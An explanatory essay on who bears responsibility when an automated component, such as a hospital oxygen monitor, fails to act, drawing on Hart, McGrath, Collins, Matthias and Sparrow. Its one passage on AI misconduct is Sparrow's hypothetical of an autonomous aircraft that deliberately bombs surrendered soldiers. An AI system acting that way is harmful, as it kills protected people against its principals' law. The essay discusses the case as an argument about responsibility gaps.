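# Who answers when an automated component fails to act: roles and responsibility in human-machine teams

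## What it means for an automated component to fail to act

A human-machine team consists of people and automated components that divide a task and depend on each other to do their parts. An automated component is a machine or program, such as an alarm, an emergency braking system or an AI agent, that has a task within a larger system and performs it without step-by-step human direction. When a team fails to do something it should have done, people usually find the fault by asking whose job it was. If it was a machine's job, it is much less clear who is responsible, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree. Some hold that in certain cases no one is responsible. Others place the responsibility on a person who was in control, or on the organisations that built the system and put it to use. Still others think the component itself can have obligations and fail to meet them.

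### The ward case

In a hypothetical case, an automated monitor on a hospital ward at night measures a patient's blood oxygen through a finger sensor and is supposed to page the nurse when it falls. The nurse is busy with other patients and relies on the page. The patient's oxygen falls, but no page goes out, and the patient comes to harm that the nurse would have prevented had she known.

The monitor could have failed to page for several reasons. In the threshold variant, it pages only after the patient's oxygen drops by a set amount. The maker set that amount too high, and a smaller drop was enough to harm this patient. In the sensor variant, the settings were sound, but the hospital let the sensor deteriorate, so it kept giving healthy readings after the patient was no longer healthy. In the learned-model variant, the maker had trained a model on recordings of past patients to recognise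 a dangerous fall, but the model missed this patient's fall because it followed a pattern no one had foreseen.

### When silence counts as a failure

A working monitor sends no page for most of the night, and nobody calls that a failure. The harmful silence was physically the same, since no signal left the device. It was a failure because the people on the ward could rightly expect the monitor to page them at that moment.

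People, too, are always not doing countless things. The legal philosopher Kate Greasley (2023), in *How Omissions Aren’t Special*, observes that by working as an academic she fails to prevent whatever hardship she might have relieved as a nurse. But Zimmerman (1981), in *Taking Some of the Mystery out of Omissions*, writes that "no omission is merely a not-doing". An omission is something a person did not do although she had a duty to do it, she would ordinarily have done it, or any decent person in her position would have done it.

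Clarke (2012), in *Absence of action*, draws a stranger conclusion from a homely example. He means to buy milk on the way home, gets distracted and forgets. Where in the world is his omission? It is not his driving, which has other causes and other features, and it is not whatever was going on in the shop. Clarke thinks that in many such cases there is nothing at all that is the omission, only an absence. What makes the absence count, on the account in his later book, is some "norm, standard, or ideal" that called for the act, such as a promise to his wife. Something similar happens to anyone who investigates the ward. The monitor's records will contain readings, settings and no page. The expectation that turns the missing page into a failure is somewhere else, in the manual, the purchase contract and the habits of the night staff. (Whether an absence can cause anything is a separate dispute,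 which matters for finding fault by role.)

In a review of Clarke's book *Omissions*, Nelkin and Rickless complain that he doesn't settle which norms can make a failure to act an omission, for instance whether departing from a habit is enough. This vagueness matters less in the milk example than for a machine, because the norm that called for a page is a specification, which is not obviously the same kind of thing as a promise. A promise binds the person who made it, whereas a specification, if it binds anyone, binds the people who undertook to supply a monitor that meets it.

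Engineers can define failure without mentioning duty. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a service failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. This can happen because the system does not comply with its functional specification, or because the specification described the system's function badly. Two of the ward's variants illustrate these causes. With a decayed sensor, the monitor as a whole breaks its specification. With a threshold that is too high, the monitor meets its specification, but the specification was wrong about what the ward needed.

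The learned-model variant is harder to classify. If the specification was "page the nurse when the patient's oxygen falls dangerously", the monitor violated it. If the specification was a detection rate on test recordings, the monitor may well have met it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes machine-learning systems as often under-specified, meaning that they achieve goals without explicit instructions for doing so, and that leaves room for both readings.

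Whether a failure counts as an omission may also depend on ability. Suppose Clarke had forgotten the trip to the shop, but his car battery was dead anyway. He would say that he failed to go but did not omit to go, since he could not have gone. By that standard, a monitor with a dead sensor fails to act but does not omit to act. The engineers' usage is wider and more convenient here. It defines a failure to act, or omission, as not doing something that one was expected or required to do, so the monitor's silence qualifies in all three variants.

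Greasley adds that many negligent omissions are also activities that someone performs badly. An anaesthetist who does not notice a disconnected oxygen pipe is practising bad medicine, and an air traffic controller who does not warn two pilots is controlling traffic badly. Neither resembles a bystander who watches a child drown and does nothing. The monitor also differs from the bystander, because it was running all night and monitoring badly.

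### Hart's senses of responsibility

Calling the monitor "responsible" for the harm could mean several things, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated with a story about a drunken sea captain. *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'* (Boxer, 2014), a chapter in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*, sets out the story and labels each use of the word. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of everyone on the ship (role responsibility). He drank every night of the voyage and was responsible for the ship's loss, though he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible (causal responsibility). Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, despite a rumour that he was insane (capacity responsibility). Courts then held him responsible for his negligence and for the lost lives and property, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. Hart classed both the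 legal and the moral responsibility as liability responsibility.

The causal sense of responsibility is the easiest to apply to the ward because it does not require a person; even a storm can be causally responsible. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. On the ward, that set includes the patient's illness, the nurse's absence, the missing page and the reason it was missing. Depending on the variant, that reason was the maker's setting, the hospital's neglect of the sensor or the gap in the model's training. The monitor is therefore causally responsible in every variant, and so are several people. This settles very little, because someone can be one of many causes and still be entirely blameless.

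Hart tied role responsibility to a person who occupies a distinctive place or office in a social organisation, with specific duties to look after others or to advance the organisation's aims. He used "role" loosely enough that if two friends on a mountaineering expedition agree that one will see to the food and the other to the maps, each has a role responsibility. But a soldier whose officer tells him to pick up one piece of litter has a duty that we would not normally call "a responsibility". Hart was not sure what made the difference, but his best guess was that responsibilities are the more complex or extensive duties, which require care and attention over a long time.

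If a nurse sat by the bed to track a patient's oxygen through the night, everyone would call it her responsibility. A monitor can take over that task, but Porter and colleagues argue that it does not take on her duty. They divide role responsibility into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and assign AI systems only tasks, because AI systems are not voluntary: "they cannot choose not to act as they do". They also write a machine's omission as "omission*" to distinguish it from a human one. Most philosophers and lawyers share their view of AI systems, but the framework takes it as a starting assumption, so it will not persuade someone who thinks that a role can create obligations for whatever fills it.

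Ordinary language gives the majority some support. Boxer points out that the opposite of being responsible in the role sense is being non-responsible, while the opposite of a responsible person is an irresponsible one. Boxer also notes that only someone who has responsibilities can be irresponsible. People readily call a monitor unreliable, but calling it irresponsible sounds like a joke.

Capacity responsibility means having the psychological abilities that responsibility requires, namely understanding, reasoning and self-control. The nurse, the maker's engineers and the hospital's managers have these abilities, but a device that compares a number with a threshold does not. The learned model in the ward case only recognises patterns in recordings, which is a more impressive ability but is not self-control. It is harder to say whether more capable AI agents are different, and the fourth view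 partly depends on the answer.

### Answering, deserving blame and having to pay

Hart's liability sense of responsibility is too broad for the ward, as an example from Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) shows. A driver runs into a parked car. The parked car's owner may expect an explanation, and may criticise the driver if he shrugs and walks off, but should not blame him for the collision straight away. The driver might justify what he did by explaining that he swerved to avoid a small boy. He might instead excuse it by explaining that the steering suddenly failed in a car he had maintained conscientiously. The steering failure would not excuse him if he had never had the car checked.

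The driver is answerable from the start, meaning that others can rightly ask him to explain and justify what happened. He is blameworthy, or deserving of moral criticism, only if his answer is not good enough. Duff calls this later stage "liability" and includes criminal conviction in it. It is useful to keep that word for having to pay, repair the damage or undergo punishment, because the law sometimes imposes these without blame. Duff cites an English offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled waters. A person can be guilty of it without knowing, or having any reason to know, what was happening, and Duff thinks such convictions are unjust. He is more accepting of the rule for shopkeepers who sell unsafe food. They must answer for it in court whether or not they were at fault, but they escape conviction if they prove that they took all reasonable precautions.

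Moral answerability, on Duff's account, normally works like the shopkeeper's. People have to answer even for harm they cause by innocent accident. On the ward this means that a good many people owe an explanation, and the quality of their answers varies:

- **The maker, for the threshold.** It might argue that a more sensitive setting would have produced so many false pages that nurses would have stopped responding. If that is right, it is a justification. If nobody tested it, it is an afterthought.
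- **The hospital, for the sensor.** Its position is that of the driver whose steering failed, and almost everything depends on the maintenance log.
- **The nurse, for not coming.** "No page reached me" is a complete answer, unless her role also included checking on the patient herself.

Responsibility is hardest to settle in the learned-model variant. Porter and colleagues hold an actor morally responsible for an outcome only if it was a cause of the outcome, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, it must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. The case stipulates that no one had foreseen the pattern, but someone might still have been able to, so an investigator would want to know how varied the recordings were and who chose them. If no one could reasonably have foreseen the pattern, the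 maker and the hospital must still answer for the failure, but they can justify what they did and no one deserves blame. Some philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Someone may still have to pay, for example under strict product liability, which makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of fault.

The monitor cannot answer for itself in the sense described by Gardner (2008) in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*. Gardner treats the ability to answer as the most basic kind of responsibility. It is the ability to give an account of oneself as a rational being by offering a justification or an excuse, even a poor one. People can also explain their conduct by a gust of wind or a muscle disorder, but then they describe themselves as objects that something happened to. The monitor's log provides only this second kind of explanation. It can show that the reading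 never crossed the threshold, but that fact was not the monitor's reason for staying silent, because the monitor had no reasons. An AI agent could generate a paragraph that reads exactly like a justification, and a large part of defending the fourth view is showing that this amounts to giving one.

All of these questions are asked after the harm, to find those who might answer for it. Role responsibility is mostly forward-looking, since it settles who is to do what before the shift begins. Asking "whose job was it?" joins the two by using that earlier assignment to find the person who must answer. This works only if the assignment was sensible. Porter and colleagues suggest that a role responsibility should be clearly stated, suited to the context, achievable with the actor's abilities and support, and free of conflict with the actor's other duties. "Page the nurse whenever the patient's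 oxygen falls" is clear, but it was not achievable for a model that had never encountered this patient's pattern. The people who assigned the task may have to answer for that, even if they did nothing wrong during the night.

### A team or a person with a tool

The nurse and the monitor form a team because they divide the work. The monitor tracks the patient's oxygen and the nurse responds, so she cannot do her part until the monitor has done its own. If she had measured the oxygen each hour with a hand-held meter, the meter would have been only equipment, because keeping watch would have remained her task and forgetting a measurement would have been her omission.

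*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) identifies this sort of dependence as one of the things that separate a team from simple tool use. Another is duration, since a team usually exists for more than one interaction. The ward meets both criteria. It meets much less of a fuller definition that the paper quotes from an earlier review, which also requires roles that adapt as the work goes on, mutual communication, shared intentions, and trust.

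Researchers disagree about what "team" means. Hughes and Habli read 252 papers on "human-AI teaming" and set aside 111 that used the phrase only for the performance of a system with humans and AI in it and gave no further information about the setup. The 53 experimental papers left after screening covered five quite different types of team. In one experiment, a person and a facial-recognition system decided whom to admit to a building; in another, two people and an AI photographed targets from the air. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings about one type apply to another.

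Questions of fault require only a thin sense of "team", in which one task is divided into parts that depend on each other. The monitor need not be anyone's colleague, and it may or may not be a duty-bearer, an entity that can owe a duty and therefore fail in it. A human monitor would have been a duty-bearer, so the inquiry could have started with her. Here an automated monitor did not do its task, and the inquiry still has to determine who failed in a duty.

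## How a team assigns fault by role

In a team made up only of people, it is usually possible to say whose job it was to act. *Rex v Pittwood*, an English criminal case of 1902, is a simple example. Pittwood was a gatekeeper at a level crossing near Glastonbury, and his job was to keep the gate shut whenever a train was passing. One July afternoon he propped the gate open for a cart, forgot about it and went to lunch. About ten minutes later a train hit a hay cart on the crossing. A man named White died, another was seriously injured, and three more saved themselves by jumping off. The train driver saw the cart only from a few yards away and could not stop.

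Neither the men on the hay cart nor the driver of the earlier cart shut the gate, but Pittwood stood trial for manslaughter. The court convicted him because he had a duty to keep the gate shut to protect the public. He owed that duty under a contract with the railway company. White, the man killed, was not a party to the contract, but the judge held that it could still oblige Pittwood to protect other people. Criminal courts rarely convict people for failing to prevent harm. As Greasley observes, it is unthinkable that the criminal law should concern itself with such failures in general, and Pittwood's case is one of a handful that English lawyers cite as exceptions.

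Pittwood had opened the gate himself, and the court called his conduct misfeasance, which means doing a task badly rather than leaving it undone. This distinction probably mattered little, though, because shutting the gate would still have been Pittwood's job if a farmer had opened it and wandered off.

### Which omission was a cause

White would have lived if Pittwood, the driver of the earlier cart, or any passer-by had shut the gate. The simplest test of causation asks whether the harm would have happened anyway, and by that test each of their omissions caused his death. Yet most people would say that Pittwood's omission caused it and a passer-by's did not.

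McGrath examines this puzzle in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory* (2002), using an argument she later developed in a well-known 2005 paper. Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, doesn't water it either. If Barry's omission caused the death, it is hard to see why Carlos's didn't, because a promise doesn't seem like something that could make a causal difference. So it seems that either no omissions are causes or vastly more of them are than anyone believes. The philosopher David Lewis was willing to accept the second option, and thought people leave most of these causes out because mentioning them would be pointless. McGrath replies that people do more than leave Carlos out. If asked, Alice would sincerely deny that he had anything to do with the plant's death.

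McGrath's own solution is that norms help determine which omissions are causes. These norms can't all be moral. If Kathy arrives late because her alarm clock didn't ring, the clock's failure to ring is a cause of her lateness, although it had no moral duty to ring. Reasonable expectations aren't enough to identify the cause either. Suppose that Larry, a habitual liar, promises to water the plant and then fabricates evidence that innocent Iris will do it. If nobody waters the plant and it dies, Larry's omission killed it, even though everyone would reasonably have expected Iris to water it.

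She settles on what is "normal", meaning what should happen according to some standard in force. On her account, an omission causes an event if the missing act would have prevented the event and if, supposing something had prevented it, it would have been normal for that act to do so. The standard can come from a promise, a biological function, a regular habit or the design of an artefact. The standard has little to do with frequency, since an unreliable alarm clock is still supposed to ring on time.

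By the railway's standard, it was the gatekeeper's job to prevent accidents at the crossing, so his failure to act was a cause and the passer-by's was not. The hospital monitor's failure to page the nurse is also a cause, because monitors of that kind are supposed to page. On McGrath's account, then, we can call a machine's omission a cause without assuming that the machine has duties.

Many philosophers will find it odd to make causation depend on norms, since it looks as natural a relation as gravity. McGrath concedes that her account might describe only when people are willing to call an omission a cause. *Absence and Abnormality*, a later article in the journal *Analysis*, argues that such accounts fail for mechanisms of "double prevention", in which one thing stops another that would have stopped the outcome.

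Who wins this argument hardly matters for finding fault. Investigators need roles to pick out which omissions to pursue if every omission is a cause, and they need them even more if none is. A greater limitation is that McGrath's test counts an omission as a cause if it violates even one standard in force. A railway inspector who should have visited the crossing that day would also count as a cause of White's death. Investigators would still have to choose among the people her test identifies.

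### From a cause to a fault

To blame someone on the list for failing in a role, an investigator has to establish five things:

1. A role existed, and this person held it.
2. The role included the task.
3. The holder could have done the task, and knew or should have known that it needed doing.
4. The holder did not do it.
5. No excuse applies.

Pittwood's defence mostly attacked the last of these. It suggested that forgetting a gate was mere inattention, which fell short of criminal negligence. The court thought it was gross negligence. Witnesses also testified that the road was not really public, which bears on whether his task included protecting the public.

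In less clear cases, the first difficulty is often deciding what the role included. In *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins points out that roles are often loosely defined, and that the people with the most power, such as prime ministers, tend to have the vaguest ones.

A role can also demand things that nobody has asked for. Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, calls the instructions and expectations that other people place on a role-holder "imposed" demands. "Derived" demands follow from the purpose of the role in the situation, even if no one has thought of them. For example, a party whip may order a legislator to vote for something that is both wrong and contrary to the party's manifesto. The order is an imposed demand, but the legislator also has a derived demand to refuse it. Similarly, if Pittwood had instructions to shut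 the gate for scheduled trains and heard an unscheduled one coming, he would have had to shut it for that one too, and the lack of an instruction would not have excused him.

### Why a job binds the person who holds it

Anyone can write a job description, so something more must explain why it morally binds a particular person. Michael Hardimon's *Role Obligations* (1994) defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role, such as citizen, sister or bus driver. The role's function determines what the requirement is, and the requirement's force "flows from the role", in the words that Simmons quotes. Hardimon thinks role obligations are central to morality. He rejects what he calls the standard view, which holds that people acquire the obligations of contractual roles by signing on for them, and that the obligations of other roles, such as being a sister,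 are deeply problematic if they exist at all.

This suggests that in an ordinary job like Pittwood's, accepting the job puts a person in a role, and the function of that role determines what the person owes. Pittwood accepted the job of gatekeeper and never had to agree separately to protect hay carts. The Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineers puts even more weight on acceptance. In its terminology standard, *Z94.15*, responsibility "originates when one accepts the assignment", and accepting it makes a person answerable to whoever assigned it.

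Other people can then rely on the person who accepted. Collins argues that in an organisation of more than about 150 people, members cannot all know each other or follow the details of each other's work. They can therefore often reasonably do their own part and trust that others are doing theirs. The train driver could assume that the gate was shut, and the men on the cart could take an open gate to mean that no train was coming. If they had all had to check for themselves, there would have been little point in employing a gatekeeper.

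### Who held the back-up duties

That trust is no longer reasonable once someone learns that a colleague is not doing his part. A porter who noticed the open gate and the empty hut could not have excused himself by saying that the gate was Pittwood's job. Even if nobody noticed, someone may have been responsible for checking. An investigator who has found the holder of a role should therefore also ask who was to check on him, who was to warn others if he stopped, and who was to replace him. If the railway company had arranged no relief for Pittwood's lunch break, someone in its offices had designed a role that was likely to fail every lunchtime.

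Collins argues that the people who set up a group or hand out its roles can themselves fail in their duties by not assigning back-up roles, not installing checks or recruiting too few members. She accepts that expecting them to provide for every new circumstance would be too demanding. Still, she argues that whenever a group agent (a group, such as a company, with its own decision-making procedure) fails in a duty, at least one member has failed in a duty at some point. Christian List, Philip Pettit and several other philosophers disagree, and hold that a group can be to blame when none of its members is. Collins's claim is weaker than saying that some member is always to blame, because she allows that a member can fail in a duty without deserving blame, for instance because of a false but reasonable belief.

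The person who originally held a duty is still responsible when someone else fails to check that it was done. The legal theorist Andrew Simester holds that one person's failure to prevent a harm cannot relieve another of causal responsibility for it. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, presses him to explain more fully why the law should treat omissions as causes rather than as a separate ground of responsibility. If Simester is right, a negligent inspector would have been tried alongside Pittwood, not in his place.

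### Many hands, and tasks that nobody had

The more back-up roles there are, the more people may be partly at fault. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) quotes Pettit's account of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. According to Pettit, the official inquiry blamed careless management and weak checks at the company that ran the ferry, but no court found an individual whose fault was serious enough to match the disaster. This is an example of what Thompson in 1980 called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible".

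Sometimes one person is at fault, and the only difficulty is identifying them in a large organisation. Good records of who held which role help a great deal in such cases. They help much less when many people each did something slightly wrong and the effects added up. Porter and colleagues regard AI as an especially bad case, because data scientists, designers, safety engineers, operators and regulators can all influence what one system does.

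The task may also have been nobody's job. In 1979 an Air New Zealand jet on an incorrect flight path hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people. The Royal Commission placed more blame on the "incompetent administrative airline procedures" that had made the mistake possible than on the people who made it. In *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* (2017), Collins uses the crash to illustrate a collective duty gap, in which a group has caused harm that someone should remedy, but no member did anything bad enough to acquire a duty to remedy it. Unlike a responsibility gap, which concerns who is to blame for what happened, a duty gap concerns what someone must do now, such as compensating the families.

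Collins thinks duty gaps are easier to deal with, because people can acquire duties without being at fault. Suppose Bert and Charles have committed to each other to put on free concerts in the town square. Despite taking reasonable care, Bert drops his piano on Anne's foot, and he can't pay her hospital bill. Collins says Charles should help to pay, because people who exchange commitments to a shared end take on a duty to support each other in pursuing it, which includes repairing the damage. Her solution fills only part of the gap at Air New Zealand. A safety engineer has presumably committed to keeping passengers safe, but someone who cleans the cabins may not have committed to any of the airline's aims. It is also often unclear whether colleagues have exchanged commitments at all, and in those cases Collins relies on what a reasonable person would conclude.

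Collins's account of what should happen before the harm is more useful to an investigator. If Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, had a duty to operate in Syria but no procedures for doing so, no member would have a role that covered the task. Collins argues that the charity's duty would then become a duty to create such roles, and that members would have to use their existing roles to get this onto the agenda. An investigator who finds that a task was nobody's job can therefore still ask whether the organization should have assigned it. If nobody at the hospital had the job of finding out which patients its monitor's learned model handled badly, the hospital may have had a duty to give that job to someone.

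This works best inside a single organisation. Björnsson's *Group duties without decision-making procedures* summarises Collins's view that a group can bear duties only if it has a procedure for making decisions as a group. On this view, talk of a looser group's duties really refers to the duties each member has to coordinate with the others. The hospital and the monitor's maker each have such a procedure, but they don't have one together. If the missing job was to tell the maker about patients whom the model had misjudged, then no single group failed to create the role, and we can say at most that each organisation should have approached the other.

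### The same steps with a machine in the role

Suppose the railway had replaced Pittwood with an automatic barrier, and the barrier had stayed up. An investigator could still establish that the barrier had a task, probably more easily than with Pittwood, because an engineer would have written the task down. The breach would also be easy to establish, because the barrier should have come down and didn't. As with Kathy's alarm clock, we can say this without accusing the machine of anything.

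Even the task is narrower when a machine performs it. A specification consists of what Collins calls imposed demands, and a simple machine cannot work out any others. In one variant of the ward case, the maker set the monitor's threshold too high. A human assistant with the same instruction who saw the patient turning blue before his oxygen fell by the set amount should have called the nurse anyway, because the purpose of her role would have required it. The monitor only had to compare two numbers, and it did so correctly all night. Whoever wrote the instruction is responsible for any mismatch between the instruction and its purpose.

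It is harder to show that anyone accepted the job of watching this patient's oxygen through the night, as a human watcher would have. The monitor was given the job without being asked to accept it. The maker agreed to supply a device that met a specification, the hospital took on the patient's care, and the nurse started her shift on the understanding that she would get a page, but none of them agreed to do the watching. The lack of acceptance does not prove that the monitor had no duty. If Hardimon is right, a sister has obligations she never agreed to, so someone who thinks a machine can owe a duty could say the same of a monitor. They would still have to show that a monitor is the kind of thing that can owe one.

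The knowledge step also fails. In the threshold variant, the monitor had stored the correct reading, but nothing in the device connected that reading with danger. It is even stranger to say that the monitor *should* have known. Pittwood should have remembered the gate in the sense that he would have remembered if he had taken more care, but the monitor could not have taken more care. "It should have known" can only mean that a better monitor would have detected the fall, and that is a criticism of the people who designed this one or chose to buy it.

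For a similar reason, a device has no excuses: an excuse answers an accusation, and nobody can sensibly accuse a device. A broken meter might clear a human watcher of blame, but a decayed sensor in an automated monitor clears no one and suggests that whoever was responsible for maintaining it is at fault.

When a machine fails to act, the investigator finds a task and a breach, but no one who accepted the task, should have known better or needs an excuse. The investigator must then turn to the duties to check, warn and replace. These make up most of the case, whereas with Pittwood they came second, after the court had dealt with the man himself. Because so much depends on these duties, it becomes tempting to assign ones that no one could perform. Porter and colleagues give the example of expecting a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously.

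### The duty to signal that one cannot continue

Pittwood could have gone to lunch safely if he had told a colleague, who could have minded the gate or at least shut it. Good teams rely on such warnings so heavily that people seldom state the rule, but *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein et al., 2004) includes it in what it calls the Basic Compact. The compact is an agreement, often tacit, to work towards shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. Its parties must keep renewing it and repair misunderstandings as they notice them. Anyone who intends to drop out must signal this to the others. For instance, a driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers that he is no longer predictable.

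Klein and colleagues' first challenge for designers is to build automated agents that meet the requirements of such a compact. In software designed for teamwork, an agent typically already notified its teammates when it had failed or was about to fail. Klein and colleagues also wanted agents to understand and accept the team's goals and their own roles, and to be able to signal that they are "unable or unwilling to fully participate". They thought that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the compacts that people make. At best, they imagined, some future agents might join a team the way a young child or a novice can.

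An AI agent can now report in fluent sentences that it is stuck, so some of the signalling is easier than it looked in 2004. But the compact also requires a commitment to signal, and a fluent report does not show that an agent has made one. The nurse does not need a commitment from the monitor if its signal is dependable. If the signal fails to come, the missing commitment matters again, because someone other than the monitor led her to rely on it.

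Signals are also hard to design. Klein and colleagues describe how aircraft automation can compensate for a problem, such as ice on one wing, without the crew noticing. When the automation reaches its limit, the pilots have to take over late and unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds when a value crosses a threshold, but they argue that rigid thresholds tend to produce agents that alert people too soon and too often, or too late. People sometimes have to make up for missing signals themselves. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a brigade commander telephoned one of his staff to make sure the staff member had seen an important change on a shared display, because the technology gave the commander no way to tell.

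How much a signal would have helped the patient depends on why the monitor was silent. If the sensor had decayed, a signal could have helped a lot. A monitor that tested its own sensor could have reported the fault, and the nurse could then have measured the patient's oxygen with a hand-held meter. The monitor could also have sent her a brief message every few minutes to confirm that it was working, so that she would have noticed if the messages stopped. Without such signals, she could not tell whether a quiet monitor meant a healthy patient or a broken sensor. If nobody at the maker or the hospital had provided for one, someone can be asked to answer for the omission.

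A self-test would not have revealed a badly chosen threshold, because the device was working as its makers intended. In that case, an investigator would turn to the people who chose the threshold. The learned model is the hardest case. It could have warned the nurse if it had a way to detect that this patient was unlike those in its training recordings, but suppose it had none and no one could reasonably have expected it to need one. The hospital could hardly have assigned anyone to watch for a weakness that nobody suspected. It might still have told the nurse to check on every patient regularly, whatever the monitor showed. If that would have been too much to ask of one nurse with a full ward, the investigator has examined every role in the hospital without finding anyone who failed in a duty.

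## The view that sometimes no one is responsible

Some philosophers think that no one is responsible for some of the harms that machines cause. If they are right, an investigator who finds no fault in any role at the hospital may not have overlooked anyone. Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, put this view forward in a 2004 paper. According to The Irish Times (2023), the philosopher John Danaher calls the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal", but it has since become the usual starting point for the debate.

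### Matthias on control and foresight

According to Matthias (2004) in *The responsibility gap*, people ordinarily hold a machine's operator responsible while the machine works as its maker specified, and hold the maker responsible when it does not. Matthias thinks the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator, because it tells the operator what to expect. This applies even to a candle, which has an unwritten manual. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

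Learning machines upset this arrangement, because their behaviour depends partly on what they have learned, and no manual can list that. The argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. This includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. The makers and operators of some learning machines cannot predict or control what those machines do in a particular situation.
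3. So the makers and operators are not responsible for the harm that results.
4. No one else has enough control to be responsible either.
5. So some harms have no responsible party.

Most of Matthias's paper supports the second step. A programmer can read every line of an ordinary program she has written, so she is responsible for its errors. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its designers can only test it and observe the results. If a machine keeps learning while in use, even those tests go out of date, and the machine has to make some errors to learn.

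In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower fails to act, leaving an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

The manufacturer did know that such lifts sometimes leave people waiting. Matthias replies that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't settle the question of responsibility. But general foresight is enough for blame when the risk was unreasonable. A man who drives on bald tyres can't predict which corner he will skid on, but we still blame him for the crash. Matthias's argument is much stronger when the risk was worth taking and everyone took proper care.

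The paper is mainly about the people involved and offers little defence of the fourth step. Matthias later suggested that the law might fill the gap by holding the machine itself responsible. In *From coder to creator* (2009), he proposed five criteria for this purely legal kind of responsibility.

### Sparrow's three suspects

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft bombs them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. Had a human pilot done this, he would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow considers who should face it instead:

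1. It is ethical to use a weapon in war only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent, because an autonomous weapon can make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because her orders influence the weapon's choice of target but do not determine it.
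4. The weapon is not responsible, because it cannot suffer, and so nobody can punish it.
5. There are no other candidates, so no one is responsible.
6. So it is unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Child soldiers make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not really control them, but the children don't understand enough to deserve punishment. He expects intelligent machines to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future. If an army always blamed the commanding officer, it would sometimes punish her for things she could not control.

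Sparrow's argument applies only to weapons that choose their own targets in a strong sense. He treats a weapon that is only unpredictable like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the firing accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. He also thinks that if makers disclose a limitation, responsibility passes to whoever uses the weapon anyway. A hospital monitor is much closer to artillery than to a child soldier, even if it contains a learned model. By Sparrow's reasoning, a hospital that installs a monitor with a known rate of missed emergencies has accepted responsibility for them. Any claim that no one is responsible for a missed emergency on the ward therefore has to rest on Matthias's argument.

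### Whether a missing page can leave a gap

Oimann (2023) surveys the debate about autonomous weapons in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* and separates easy cases from hard ones. In an easy case, someone uses the weapon as a tool to commit a crime. In a hard case, the weapon causes harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly, and only these cases can leave a responsibility gap.

In two of the three variants of the ward case, someone is at fault for ordinary negligence, because either the hospital let the sensor decay or the maker set the threshold without proper testing. In the third, the threshold was a sensible compromise. The maker is still responsible for it and can justify it, so there is no responsibility gap.

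Matthias seems to confuse having a justification with not being responsible when he discusses a system for diagnosing lung cancer. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. He concludes that the programmer is not responsible for the false alarms because he did the best he could. It would be more natural to say that the programmer is responsible for them and has a good justification.

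That leaves the learned model, which missed a pattern no one had foreseen. People may have no way to stop a machine from doing something harmful, but when a machine fails to act, other people can often do what it should have done. The nurse could have looked in on the patient, and the hospital could have scheduled regular checks. So several people had some control over the outcome, but if the pattern really was unforeseeable, none of them had reason to think this patient needed more than the monitor. The argument for a responsibility gap therefore depends almost entirely on the lack of foresight.

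Da Silva sets out an account by Himmelreich on which a responsibility gap exists only if a person would have been responsible had she done what the machine did. If a careful nurse at the bedside would also have missed the patient's decline, the harm was an accident of the kind medicine has always had, and the machine has not opened a gap. But if the patient was visibly grey and restless, any attentive nurse would have noticed, and one who didn't would have been to blame. The monitor cannot be blamed, so this case is the real candidate for a gap. It is also the case in which the hospital has the most to explain, since it replaced a watcher who would have noticed with a device that did not.

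The ward's model was fixed before it was installed, so it is a weaker example for Matthias's argument than his lift. A monitor that kept learning would be a better one. It might gradually stop sending the kinds of pages that night staff tended to dismiss, and no factory test could have revealed that change. But a hospital that knew its monitor was changing could have retested it every month, and if it never did, the investigator would have found an ordinary human omission.

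### Four gaps instead of one

The discussion so far has been about cases where no one can be blamed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call this the culpability gap and argue that AI can also weaken three other kinds of responsibility. They point out that the culpability gap existed before learning machines, because bureaucracies and companies can produce it too.

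A moral accountability gap arises when people become less able to explain their conduct to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient because it came from an opaque system. In the ward case, the maker's engineers might be unable to tell the family why the model missed this patient. This could happen even if someone was clearly to blame, such as a manager who had skipped the tests.

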